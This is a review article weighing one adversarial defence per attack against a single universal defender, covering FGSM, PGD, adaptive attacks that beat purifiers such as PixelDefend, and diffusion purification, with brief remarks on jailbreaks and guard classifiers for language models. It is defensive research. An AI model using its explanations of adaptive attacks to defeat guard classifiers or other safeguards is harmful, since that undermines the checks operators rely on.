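# One defence model per attack or one for all: the costs of specialised and universal adversarial defences

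## What counts as an attack, a specialised defender and a universal one

An adversarial attack deliberately alters an input to a machine-learning system so that the system makes a mistake. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They have studied these attacks mostly on image classifiers, which label what a picture shows. The change to the picture is often too faint for a person to notice. A related problem for language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

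The operator of such a system can train a separate defence model for each attack, train a single model meant to stop them all, or keep one model and update it as new attacks appear. A specialised defender is a model trained against one attack algorithm or one type of alteration. A universal defender is a single model meant to resist many attacks, including some it was not trained on. *Versatile Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Image Recognition* (Zhang, Yao and Sakurai, 2024) describes n attacks as requiring n models, M₁, M₂, … Mₙ, which a single model M′ would ideally replace. The cost comparison therefore depends on n, which is much less definite than the notation suggests.

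### How large a change the attacker may make

Zhang and colleagues show a photograph that a classifier labels "Japanese spaniel" with 96.12% confidence. After an attack, the classifier labels it "colobus", a kind of monkey, with 24.13% confidence, although the two pictures look virtually the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes can alter the label. A picture is a list of numbers, and a network responds roughly linearly to small changes in them. If an attacker changes each of n numbers by ε in the harmful direction, and the average weight on a number has size m, the output moves by about ε·m·n. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, so small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output.

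To say that a change is small, one needs a measure of size. Write x for the original picture, x′ for the altered one and δ = x′ − x for the difference, or perturbation. Most research limits δ by one of three norms:

- l-infinity: max |δᵢ| ≤ ε. Every number may change, but none by more than ε.
- l2: √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε. The ordinary straight-line distance between the two pictures stays within ε.
- l1: |δ₁| + … + |δₙ| ≤ ε. The total change has a ceiling, and the attacker may spend all of it on a few pixels.

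These limits allow quite different pictures. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and an l2 limit of 0.5, for pixel values from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 stays within the l-infinity limit but gives an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the l2 limit but is about 16 times the l-infinity limit.

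Some changes that a person would hardly mind fall outside all of these limits. Sliding a black-and-white drawing one pixel sideways changes pixel values along every edge from 0 to 1. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found leading classifiers vulnerable to simple rotations and shifts. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, changed colours by applying one function to every pixel, which could, for instance, lighten all the reds together. Because the change is uniform, it can be larger without being obvious. The attack cut one classifier's accuracy to 3.0%.

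In each of these cases, the attacker is limited to a set of permitted changes. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) defines a perturbation type as such a set, S, which may contain the changes within a norm limit or a range of rotations.

### How the attacker finds a change that works

For a given perturbation type, an attacker can use different attack algorithms to search S. The common ones use ∇ₓL, the gradient of the classifier's loss L with respect to the picture. The loss is a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer, and the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each number in the picture will increase it. Back-propagation, the calculation used to train networks, can also compute this gradient.

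Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full permitted size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), repeats that step at a smaller size and clips any number that moves more than ε from its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard, does the same from a random starting point within that limit. The two are so similar that *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library of attacks, implements BIM as PGD with the l-infinity norm and no random start. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) added a memory of earlier gradients, which steadies the direction of the steps. The resulting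 method, MI-FGSM, is the same as iterative FGSM when the weight on the memory is zero.

All four algorithms can search the same l-infinity set, so a separate defender for each may amount to four defenders for one problem. PGD can also search sets defined by other norms. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) writes it out for any of them by changing the step and the rule that pulls the picture back inside the limit. A claim that a model is "robust to PGD" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which set PGD searched.

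### Adversarial training, and why each attack step costs a pass

The standard way to build a robust classifier is adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and E is the average over the data. The inner part searches for the most damaging permitted change to each picture, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm.

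PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner part. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Follow one number whose original value is 100:

1. The algorithm picks a random start between 92 and 108, say 103.
2. It runs the picture forward through the network to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient. Suppose the gradient is positive for this number.
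3. The number goes up by 2, to 105, while every other number in the picture makes its own move.
4. The algorithm computes a fresh gradient for the changed picture. If the sign stays positive, the number goes to 107 and then to 109, which the limit cuts back to 108.
5. After seven steps the trainer feeds the altered picture to the network with its correct label and updates the weights.

Each of the seven attack steps needs its own forward and backward pass, as does the weight update, for a total of eight passes where ordinary training makes one. The steps must run in sequence because each gradient depends on the result of the previous step. The trainer also cannot save the altered pictures for the next round, because by then the weights have changed and the pictures no longer show where the network is weak. According to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues,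 2021), N attack steps can make training N + 1 times slower.

FGSM would need only two passes, but training on it may not protect against stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε learned to handle those examples but had no robustness against PGD. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The scores under attack are low, but the network was more accurate under FGSM than under PGD, so a second model just for FGSM would have added little. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD within the same set of allowed perturbations. If they are right, a specialised defender trained well against PGD also resists other gradient-based attacks within that set.

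### Counting attacks

Zhang and colleagues trained on six attacks. Five of them (FGSM, BIM, PGD, MI-FGSM and AutoAttack, a bundle of several algorithms) shared an l-infinity limit of 16/255. The sixth, named C&W after Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that succeeds, measured here by l2. The specialised design needs six models if each algorithm counts as a separate attack, but only two if each perturbation type does.

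Other ways of counting give far larger numbers. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested defences against nine attack types at twenty strengths each, which they report as 180 attacks. If every specialist cost the same amount c, one model per attack would cost 2c, 6c, 9c or 180c, depending on the unit. The last figure is the least persuasive because strengths nest, so any change within a limit of 4 is also within a limit of 8. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did as well or better at limits below the one used in training. Training one specialist per type at the greatest strength that matters would reduce the 180 models to nine, provided training succeeds at that strength.

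The argument that specialised defenders require far too many resources is weaker if it rests on the number of attack algorithms or strengths rather than the number of attack types. Covering every type is still difficult, because nobody has a complete list. Dai, Xiang and colleagues include attacks based on image compression, simulated weather and unlimited changes within a small patch. Attackers can also mix types. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that combining small changes to single pixels with a larger uniform change in brightness produces pictures that neither type allows alone. Even with a specialist for each type, a defender must decide how to use them together. Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type, may be robust to neither.

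### Defences that stand outside the model

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and place a purifier in front of it, a model that tries to remove the attacker's changes from the input. DiffPure, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds random noise to the picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise, which may remove the perturbation too. As *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains, too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much erases what the picture showed. The process is too slow for real-time use. Zhang and colleagues' defenders are also purifiers, but their network learns to translate an attacked picture back into a clean one.

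The comparable defence for language models is a guard classifier, a separate model that checks prompts, answers or both and blocks the harmful ones. The developer can retrain the guard without changing the language model.

### Three ways to score a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. When a model is tested against several attacks, average accuracy is the mean of its robust accuracies, and union accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every attack.

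Suppose a classifier labels ten pictures correctly when there is no attack. Small l-infinity noise fools it on pictures 1 to 3, a rotation on 4 to 6 and a colour shift on 7 to 9. Robust accuracy is 70% against each attack, so average accuracy is also 70%. But an attacker who can choose the attack for each picture can fool the classifier on nine of the ten, so union accuracy is 10%. If all three attacks had fooled it on the same three pictures instead, union accuracy would be 70% and average accuracy would be unchanged.

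Tramèr and Boneh regard the union as the more natural measure for security, since a real attacker has no reason to use an attack that fails. They also derive from each measure a strategy for training one model on several attack types. The "avg" strategy trains the model on the examples from every attack, and the "max" strategy trains it only on the worst example for each input. Both require running all the attacks first.

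Some benchmarks instead report the result for the worst single attack, which is 70% in the ten-picture case. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, separating vulnerability to the worst fixed attack from vulnerability to an attacker who chooses the best action for each input. The ten-picture classifier is 30% vulnerable by the first measure and 90% by the second.

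### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built after the defender has fully specified the defence, and restricted only by the agreed limits on the attacker. A clear example in the paper is the attack on PixelDefend, an early purifier. PixelDefend's inventors claimed 46% accuracy under an l-infinity limit of 0.031 and thought it impractical to attack the purifier and classifier together, because gradients were so hard to compute through the purifier. The attackers used an approximate gradient instead and reduced accuracy to 9%.

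The perturbation type in that case stayed the same. An attack can thus be unfamiliar to a defender because it makes a new kind of change, because it searches a familiar set of changes with a new algorithm, or because its designer has studied the defence. A universal defender that handles one of these may well fail on another.

### Another meaning of "universal"

Two established terms use "universal" in a different sense, to describe a perturbation that works across many images. A universal adversarial perturbation, first described in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), is a single pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most pictures it is added to. Universal adversarial training, from *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018), hardens a network against such patterns. It solves the min-max problem with one δ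 shared across many pictures instead of a fresh δ for each, so it can refine the same pattern throughout training and skip the slow inner loop.

Shafahi and colleagues report that training against one pattern shared by all images takes only twice as much computation as ordinary training. This is not an estimate for a universal defender, because a shared pattern is a more restricted attack than one tailored to each image, and the figure covers no other type of perturbation.

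## The case for training one universal defender

Researchers keep finding new attacks, and a defence built for one of them may fail against the next. An operator who relies on specialised defenders must then train, store and maintain another model. Zhang and colleagues, who compare the problem to keeping antivirus software up to date, consider this too slow and expensive. They prefer a single model that also resists attacks its developers have never seen.

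Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, also object that adversarial training forces the developer to retrain the entire classifier each time a new attack is discovered. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, add that it often makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures.

The number of defence models grows faster if the operator runs several classifiers. Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2024) write in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* that the traditional approach needs a new defence for every combination of classifier and attack. They used one model for the 28 combinations of four classifiers and seven attacks that they tested on each image dataset. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) had already presented a purifier that could transfer from one classifier to another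 and needed less data and training time than the best adversarial training of its day.

Even if specialised models take a lot of resources, a universal defender is worth training only if it nearly matches them on the attacks they were trained on and outperforms them on attacks that none of the models were trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested both conditions.

### A network that repairs attacked pictures

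Their purifier is based on Pix2pix, a method for translating one sort of image into another, such as satellite photographs into maps. A generator network G takes an attacked picture x and produces a repaired version, G(x). A discriminator network D rates patches of a picture as real or generated. The two train against each other, and the generator tries to minimise a sum of three losses:

adversarial loss + λ₁ · pixel loss + λ₂ · perceptual loss

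- The adversarial loss is high when the discriminator can tell the repaired picture from a real one. "Adversarial" refers here to the contest between the two networks and has nothing to do with attacks.
- The pixel loss, ‖y − G(x)‖₁, adds up the differences in pixel values between the repaired picture and the original, y.
- The perceptual loss, Σ aₖ‖Vₖ(y) − Vₖ(G(x))‖₁, compares the two pictures inside VGG19, an existing image classifier whose k-th layer produces the output Vₖ. It stays low if both pictures contain the same shapes and objects, even where individual pixels differ.

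Zhang and colleagues kept λ₁ at 100 for all 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They started λ₂ at 100, then cut it to 50 after 40 epochs and to 1 after 70, so that the network would learn the content of the pictures before the fine detail.

The training set had 18 pictures from each of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The researchers attacked three of each 18 with each of six algorithms, which gave 18,000 attacked pictures. The target was Inception-v3, a standard classifier. The researchers also used the same method to train six specialists, one per attack. The test used 5,000 other pictures and added a seventh attack, DeepFool, which none of the models had trained on. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear function and steps towards the nearest boundary between two classes. The test attacks had a strength of 0.01, about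 a sixth of the 16/255 used in training.

The table shows the percentage of pictures that Inception-v3 classified correctly after each model repaired them. Each middle column shows the results for a specialist model, named after the attack it trained on.

| Attack | No defence | FGSM | BIM | PGD | MI-FGSM | C&W | AutoAttack | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 100 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 93.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
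| FGSM | 25.8 | 83.2 | 70.6 | 80.7 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 80.6 | 80.4 |
| BIM | 1.8 | 75.7 | 90.4 | 73.2 | 71.3 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 87.3 |
| PGD | 2.4 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 88.4 | 77.5 | 76.6 | 83.1 | 86.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.1 | 83.6 | 77.4 | 65.3 | 86.3 | 64.5 | 67.8 | 89.3 |
| C&W | 0 | 77.1 | 77.4 | 78.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 78.1 | 88.4 |
| AutoAttack | 0.5 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 77.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 88.4 | 83.7 |
| DeepFool | 0.4 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 80.3 |

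### One model against six

Zhang and colleagues report an average of 86.03% for the universal model and 87.12% for the specialists. They consider the gap a small sacrifice for training one model instead of "seven", though they trained only six specialists. Both averages include clean pictures and DeepFool, an attack that has no specialist. The specialist figure for DeepFool, 76.34%, is the mean of six models trained on other attacks. On the six attacks that have a specialist, the universal model averages about 86.0% and the specialists 87.6%, a gap of 1.7 points rather than the 1.1 in the published averages.

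Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract that the universal model beats the specialists on both PGD and MI-FGSM. Of the six attacks, it did so only on MI-FGSM. On PGD, the universal model scored 86.76% and the specialist scored 88.4%.

The specialists' 87.6%, however, assumes that every picture reaches the right specialist, and an operator does not usually know which attack produced a picture. The average falls to 75.7% on the five attacks each specialist was not trained for, and the C&W specialist scores only 60.35% on FGSM. If all six attacks are equally common and wrong choices are spread evenly across the other five specialists, the operator must pick the right one about 86% of the time to equal the universal model. Zhang and colleagues do not make this point, though it supports their case more than the near-tie does.

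An operator who can run only one model could also use a specialist against all six attacks. The best specialist for this, trained on MI-FGSM, averages 79.5% across them. The universal model averages 6.5 points more, which is probably the best evidence in the paper that training on a mixture of attacks is worthwhile.

That lead nearly disappeared when Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a modified network in a follow-up, *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*. Over the six attacks, the universal model averaged 68.8% and the best single specialist, now the one for C&W, averaged 68.0%. The specialists averaged 70.8% when each was tested on its own attack. The universal model again beat the matching specialist on one attack out of six, this time C&W.

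The DeepFool results give little support to the claim that training on a mixture of attacks prepares a model for unknown ones. In the 2024 paper, the universal model scored 80.3%, slightly below the AutoAttack specialist's 80.7%. Randomly resizing the picture, an older defence that involves no training on attacks, reached 88.9%. In the 2025 paper, the universal model scored 72.3%, and the six specialists averaged 72.5%. DeepFool is also a fairly mild test of novelty. Like C&W, it uses the classifier's gradients to look for a small change, so only the algorithm is new. Neither paper tested the universal model on a rotation, a colour shift or a patch.

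Some of the figures are hard to explain. BIM is PGD without the random start, yet in 2024 the PGD specialist scored 88.4% on PGD and 73.2% on BIM. With 5,000 test pictures, sampling error would explain a gap of about one point, not 15. In the 2025 results, the PGD specialist scored 71.1% on PGD and 73.4% on BIM. The baselines are also inconsistent. Inception-v3 classifies 100% of clean pictures correctly in the first paper and 76.8% in the second, but its undefended accuracy under all seven attacks is identical in both. A gap of one or two points in these results is therefore weak evidence that one design is better than another.

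### Where the saving would come from

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal defender has lower training costs, but their 2024 paper gives no training hours or prices, only that training ran for 100 epochs on a consumer graphics card. The saving may be much less than six to one. In 2025 they defined the universal model's training set as all the specialists' training sets combined. One pass through the combined set takes as much computation as one pass through every separate set, so if both designs need the same number of passes, they need the same amount of computation.

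In their 2025 experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the universal model trained on 180,000 pictures, 60,000 for each of three attacks. A single model still takes less storage and means the operator doesn't have to choose between models. It saves training computation only if it needs fewer pictures per attack than a specialist does. The 2024 universal model trained on just 3,000 per attack, which is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues do not state how many their specialists used.

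Generating attacks to train this kind of purifier clearly takes less computation than generating them for adversarial training. The classifier stays fixed, so Zhang and colleagues could attack each picture once, with up to 40 steps, and reuse the result in all 100 epochs, whereas adversarial training needs fresh attacks throughout.

The drawback is that the attacks ignored the purifier, even in the test, where the attacker targeted only Inception-v3 and the purifier then repaired the result. Testing this way can make a defence look much better than it is. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet was 67.0% when the attack ignored the purifier and 40.9% when the attack included it.

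Zhang and colleagues' purifier also works to some extent with classifiers it wasn't trained for. In 2025 they took a purifier trained on attacks against Inception-v3 and placed it in front of two other networks. With InceptionResNetV2, accuracy averaged 72.0% over the six attacks, compared with 78.2% on clean images. With ResNet50V2, it averaged only 46.6%, compared with 63.8% on clean images.

### Purifiers trained without any attack

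Diffusion purifiers make a stronger case, because their training involves neither an attack nor the classifier. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing noise. The trainer takes a clean picture x₀, adds a known amount of random noise ε to get a noisy picture xₜ, and trains a network ε_θ to estimate the noise by minimising

E[ λ(t) · ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖² ]

Here t is the noise level and λ(t) sets the weight of each level. After enough training at every level, the network can start from pure noise and remove it gradually to produce a new picture.

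DiffPure uses the same network but starts partway. It first adds noise to the attacked picture xₐ, up to a chosen level t*:

x(t*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · ε

The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. If α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the formula multiplies the picture by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. An attack that moves each value by 8/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 moves it by about 0.06 on the scale used here, so the noise is roughly five times as large as the perturbation. The outlines of a dog or a lorry survive because they are much larger than either.

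The diffusion model then estimates the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this until the picture is clean. It removes the attacker's changes along with the noise, because it was trained only on clean pictures and rebuilds what such pictures normally contain. The classifier then receives the result.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* contains a proof that adding noise brings the statistical distribution of attacked pictures steadily closer to that of clean ones. This explains why the method needs no list of attacks. The theorem concerns whole populations of pictures, however. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, it does not guarantee that a particular picture will come back as a member of its original class. A second result in the DiffPure paper bounds the distance between the purified picture and the original by

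‖εₐ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

where εₐ is the attacker's perturbation, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ increases with t*. The second and third terms are the price of the noise, and they grow with the amount added.

One purifier can serve several classifiers. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* describes tests of a single, publicly available ImageNet diffusion model in front of three classifiers that had no adversarial training. Under AutoAttack with an l-infinity limit of 4/255, the classifiers kept accuracies of 40.9%, 44.4% and 43.2%, compared with 37.9%, 39.3% and 35.5% for the best adversarially trained versions of the same networks. The defender did not have to train anything, because the diffusion model already existed.

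On CIFAR-10, DiffPure outperformed three adversarially trained classifiers, each on the perturbation type it was trained against. One was trained for l-infinity changes, one for l2 changes and one for StAdv, an attack that bends the picture slightly. They scored 49.0%, 47.8% and 53.9% on their own types, while DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% with one model and one noise level. The specialists did much worse on other types. The StAdv specialist fell to 0.1% on l-infinity and 0.2% on l2, and the l-infinity specialist fell to 4.8% on StAdv. Wesego and Rooshenas note that stronger adaptive attacks have since lowered the scores of purifiers like DiffPure.

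Diffusion purifiers do not stop every attack. DiffPure cannot handle colour changes, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. Knowing the attack can still help, too. Wesego and Rooshenas found that their purifier, when it used only a diffusion model trained on clean pictures, had more trouble with l2 perturbations than with l-infinity ones. Adding a second model trained on generated attacks made it more robust.

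### Seven attacks on aerial pictures

Yu and colleagues tried the idea on aerial and satellite images. They trained one diffusion model for each of four image collections, without using any attacks, and placed each model in front of four networks. Two collections, UCM (2,100 images in 21 classes) and AID (10,000 images in 30 classes), test scene classification. The other two test labelling individual pixels.

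Five of the seven attacks used the gradients of the undefended network. The other two, Mixcut and Mixup, used a substitute network, as an attacker without access to the real one would. The main competing method in scene classification was PSGAN, a purifier that does train on attacked pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures that ResNet-18, one of the classifiers, labelled correctly. IFGSM is another name for BIM.

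| Attack | UCM, diffusion | UCM, PSGAN | AID, diffusion | AID, PSGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.00 | 84.10 | 66.52 | 80.52 |
| IFGSM | 66.48 | 38.76 | 56.44 | 61.26 |
| C&W | 66.86 | 40.19 | 57.34 | 60.86 |
| Jitter | 80.48 | 80.19 | 69.28 | 81.76 |
| Mixcut | 54.19 | 33.14 | 34.84 | 33.16 |
| Mixup | 48.95 | 25.90 | 34.50 | 29.60 |
| TPGD | 75.52 | 67.03 | 62.16 | 72.60 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 60.0 |

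On UCM, the diffusion purifier did better on six attacks and led by about 14 points on average. On AID, PSGAN did better on five and led by more than five points. Yu and colleagues call PSGAN's advantage on AID marginal, which is hard to reconcile with its 14-point lead on FGSM. ResNet-18 classifies about 96% of clean images correctly in both datasets, and neither purifier came close to restoring that accuracy under attack.

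The diffusion model generalised across attacks and classifiers but not across kinds of pictures. When Yu and colleagues used the UCM model to purify AID pictures, accuracy dropped by 3 to 21 points in all 28 combinations of classifier and attack. With ResNet-18 under C&W, it fell from 57.3% to 38.6%. An operator with several kinds of pictures may therefore need several diffusion models, though still far fewer than one for each attack and classifier.

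Training the diffusion model requires no information about the attack, but choosing the noise level does, although Yu and colleagues state that the method needs none. Their procedure purifies 100 attacked pictures at 12 noise levels and selects the level at which the classifier's internal representation of the results most resembles that of clean pictures. An operator can collect 100 examples of a new attack only after it has been in use for a while.

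This matters less if one fixed noise level would be enough. In the DiffPure experiments on CIFAR-10, the best t* was 0.075 for l-infinity, 0.1 for l2 and 0.15 for StAdv, so a defender that uses one level for all three must compromise. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, studied purifiers for AI agents that read web pages. On pages from a simulated shop, they found that estimating the noise level from the input made the agent no more robust than using a fixed level. However, they tested only l-infinity attacks, where a fixed level has the best chance of working.

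### Seconds per picture

The computation needed to run a diffusion purifier offsets part of what it saves in training. DiffPure removes noise in steps of 0.001, so a t* of 0.15 takes 150 steps, and each step runs the whole diffusion model. On an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor this took 17.14 seconds for one ImageNet picture, compared with 0.062 seconds for the classifier alone. *DRIFT* (2025) reports almost the same time, 17.07 seconds, and memory use of about 7 GB. The operator has to purify every picture, attacked or not, unless something else first picks out the suspicious ones.

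The image-translation network of Zhang and colleagues repairs a small CIFAR-10 picture in 3.5 milliseconds, while DiffPure takes 5 to 15 seconds, though on different hardware.

Newer diffusion purifiers are quicker, mainly because they take fewer steps. These are some of the measured times for a single run:

| Purifier | Steps | Input | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, V100 processor | 150 | ImageNet picture | 17.14 |
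| DiffPure, H100 processor | 100 | ImageNet picture | 4.13 |
| NADD, H100 processor | 29 | ImageNet picture | 1.08 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, original version | 200 | web page | 45.57 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, shortened version | 4 | web page | 1.05 |

NADD, the purifier of Nguyen and colleagues, kept 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. Some refinements make purification slower. The method in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which chooses a noise level for each picture, adds about five seconds per ImageNet picture.

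The fastest diffusion purifiers give up some of what made the method attractive. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) describes a purifier that works in a single step but is trained specifically for adversarial noise. *DBLP* (2025) reports 0.2 seconds per picture, also with a training objective designed for purification. A purifier that learns from adversarial noise may depend on which attacks produced that noise, so its developer may have to retrain it when a different kind of attack appears.

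Purifying images quickly is harder for agents that read web pages, because small text has to remain legible. Most diffusion purifiers shrink the picture to a fixed size, and Lin and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy by 35.7 points on questions about text in photographs. Working at full size avoids most of the loss but takes longer. The purifier also has to run several times, because the noise it adds is random and the agent's answer can change from one run to the next. With the shortened Divide-and-Conquer purifier, accuracy on unattacked photographs fell by 10.8 points when averaged over four runs and by 4.0 points with a vote over 20 runs. Each run took 1.41 seconds, so the 20-run vote needs about 28 seconds per photograph if the runs follow one another.

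## The case for one specialised defender per attack

A model trained against a single perturbation type usually resists that type better than a model trained against several. If an operator can keep one specialised model for each type and combine them with little overhead, the system should resist each attack nearly as well as the model trained against it.

Gong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training*, measured the specialists' advantage on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). They trained a separate specialist classifier against each of three types of change, l-infinity, l2 and l1, and compared these with four general models trained on all three. The first two general models used Tramèr and Boneh's "max" and "avg" strategies, the third used MSD, which picks the most damaging type at every step of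 the attack, and the fourth used MNG, in which a second network learns to generate noise. The table gives each specialist's robust accuracy (%) on its own type, next to that of the best general model on that type.

| Type | CIFAR-10, specialist | CIFAR-10, general | SVHN, specialist | SVHN, general | TinyImageNet, specialist | TinyImageNet, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 42.80 | 42.01 | 44.62 | 34.04 | 28.62 | 28.59 |
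| l2 | 63.96 | 62.75 | 63.38 | 60.19 | 42.31 | 41.43 |
| l1 | 78.11 | 62.30 | 75.03 | 66.40 | 48.65 | 46.92 |

The specialist does better in all nine comparisons, by margins ranging from 0.03 to almost 16 points. The comparison also favours the general models, since no single one achieves all the figures in the general column. Gong and colleagues cite Tramèr and Boneh's proof that, in a simplified setting, one model cannot fully resist certain pairs of attack types, and conclude that combining specialists is better than merging them.

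### Three specialists generated by small networks

Their classifier for CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, has 23.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Three separate copies need 70.6 million. To save space, Gong and colleagues use a hypernetwork, a small network that generates the weights of a larger one. They build each specialist as follows:

1. They divide the classifier's convolutional layers, which hold almost all of its parameters, into blocks of 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 weights. A layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 filters needs 16 blocks.
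2. They give each block an embedding z, a short list of adjustable numbers. The main CIFAR-10 version uses 128.
3. The hypernetwork turns each embedding into a block of weights θ in two linear steps, h = W₁z + b₁ and θ = W₂h + b₂.
4. PGD attacks the resulting classifier with one perturbation type, such as l2.
5. The trainer adjusts the hypernetwork and the embeddings until the classifier they produce labels the attacked pictures correctly. It never adjusts the generated weights directly.

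All blocks share the same W₁ and W₂, so an extra block adds 128 stored numbers rather than 36,864. Repeating the procedure for each type gives three hypernetworks with 4.9 million parameters in total.

When a picture arrives, all three generated classifiers label it, and the system uses the answer with the lowest entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability that a classifier assigns to class k. Entropy is low when a classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class. Suppose the l-infinity specialist gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, while the l2 specialist gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 40%. Their entropies are 0.33 and 0.67, so if the l1 specialist is no more certain than the first, the system answers "cat".

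Gong and colleagues summarise the results for CIFAR-10 in a single "trade-off" score:

| Defence | Parameters (millions) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One general model, "max" | 23.5 | 55.48 |
| One general model, MNG | 23.6 | 56.84 |
| Three full specialists | 70.6 | 59.74 |
| Three generated specialists | 4.9 | 58.02 |
| Three generated specialists, 64-number embeddings | 1.8 | 56.81 |

The generated specialists score less than two points below the full ones and have about 7% as many parameters. Training a smaller general model works less well. MobileNetV3-Large, which has 4.2 million parameters, scored 53.69%.

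### Where the higher score comes from

The paper describes the score as an average over attacks, but its figures work out as the mean of six numbers: clean accuracy, accuracy under each of the three types, their average, and accuracy against a worst-case attacker. An undefended classifier, with an average robust accuracy of 0.14%, still scores 15.57% because it does well on clean pictures. The separate CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, give a less favourable picture of the specialists:

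| Defence | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, "max" | 82.54 | 39.74 | 62.46 | 56.10 | 52.77 | 39.26 |
| General, MSD | 79.08 | 42.01 | 60.89 | 53.48 | 52.11 | 42.22 |
| General, MNG | 77.92 | 41.40 | 62.64 | 62.30 | 55.46 | 41.31 |
| Generated specialists | 82.28 | 40.33 | 60.28 | 68.13 | 56.32 | 40.78 |

Against the worst-case attacker, the combined specialists score 40.78%, compared with 42.22% for the single MSD model. They also trail MSD slightly on l-infinity and l2 attacks. Their higher overall score comes from clean images and from l1 attacks, where they lead by almost 15 points.

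The worst-case figures are approximate. Union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any one of the attacks, yet the specialists' union accuracy of 40.78% is higher than their 40.33% on l-infinity, and MSD's figures have the same problem. The 1.4-point gap is therefore too small to show that MSD is better, but it does not support the claim that specialists are better either.

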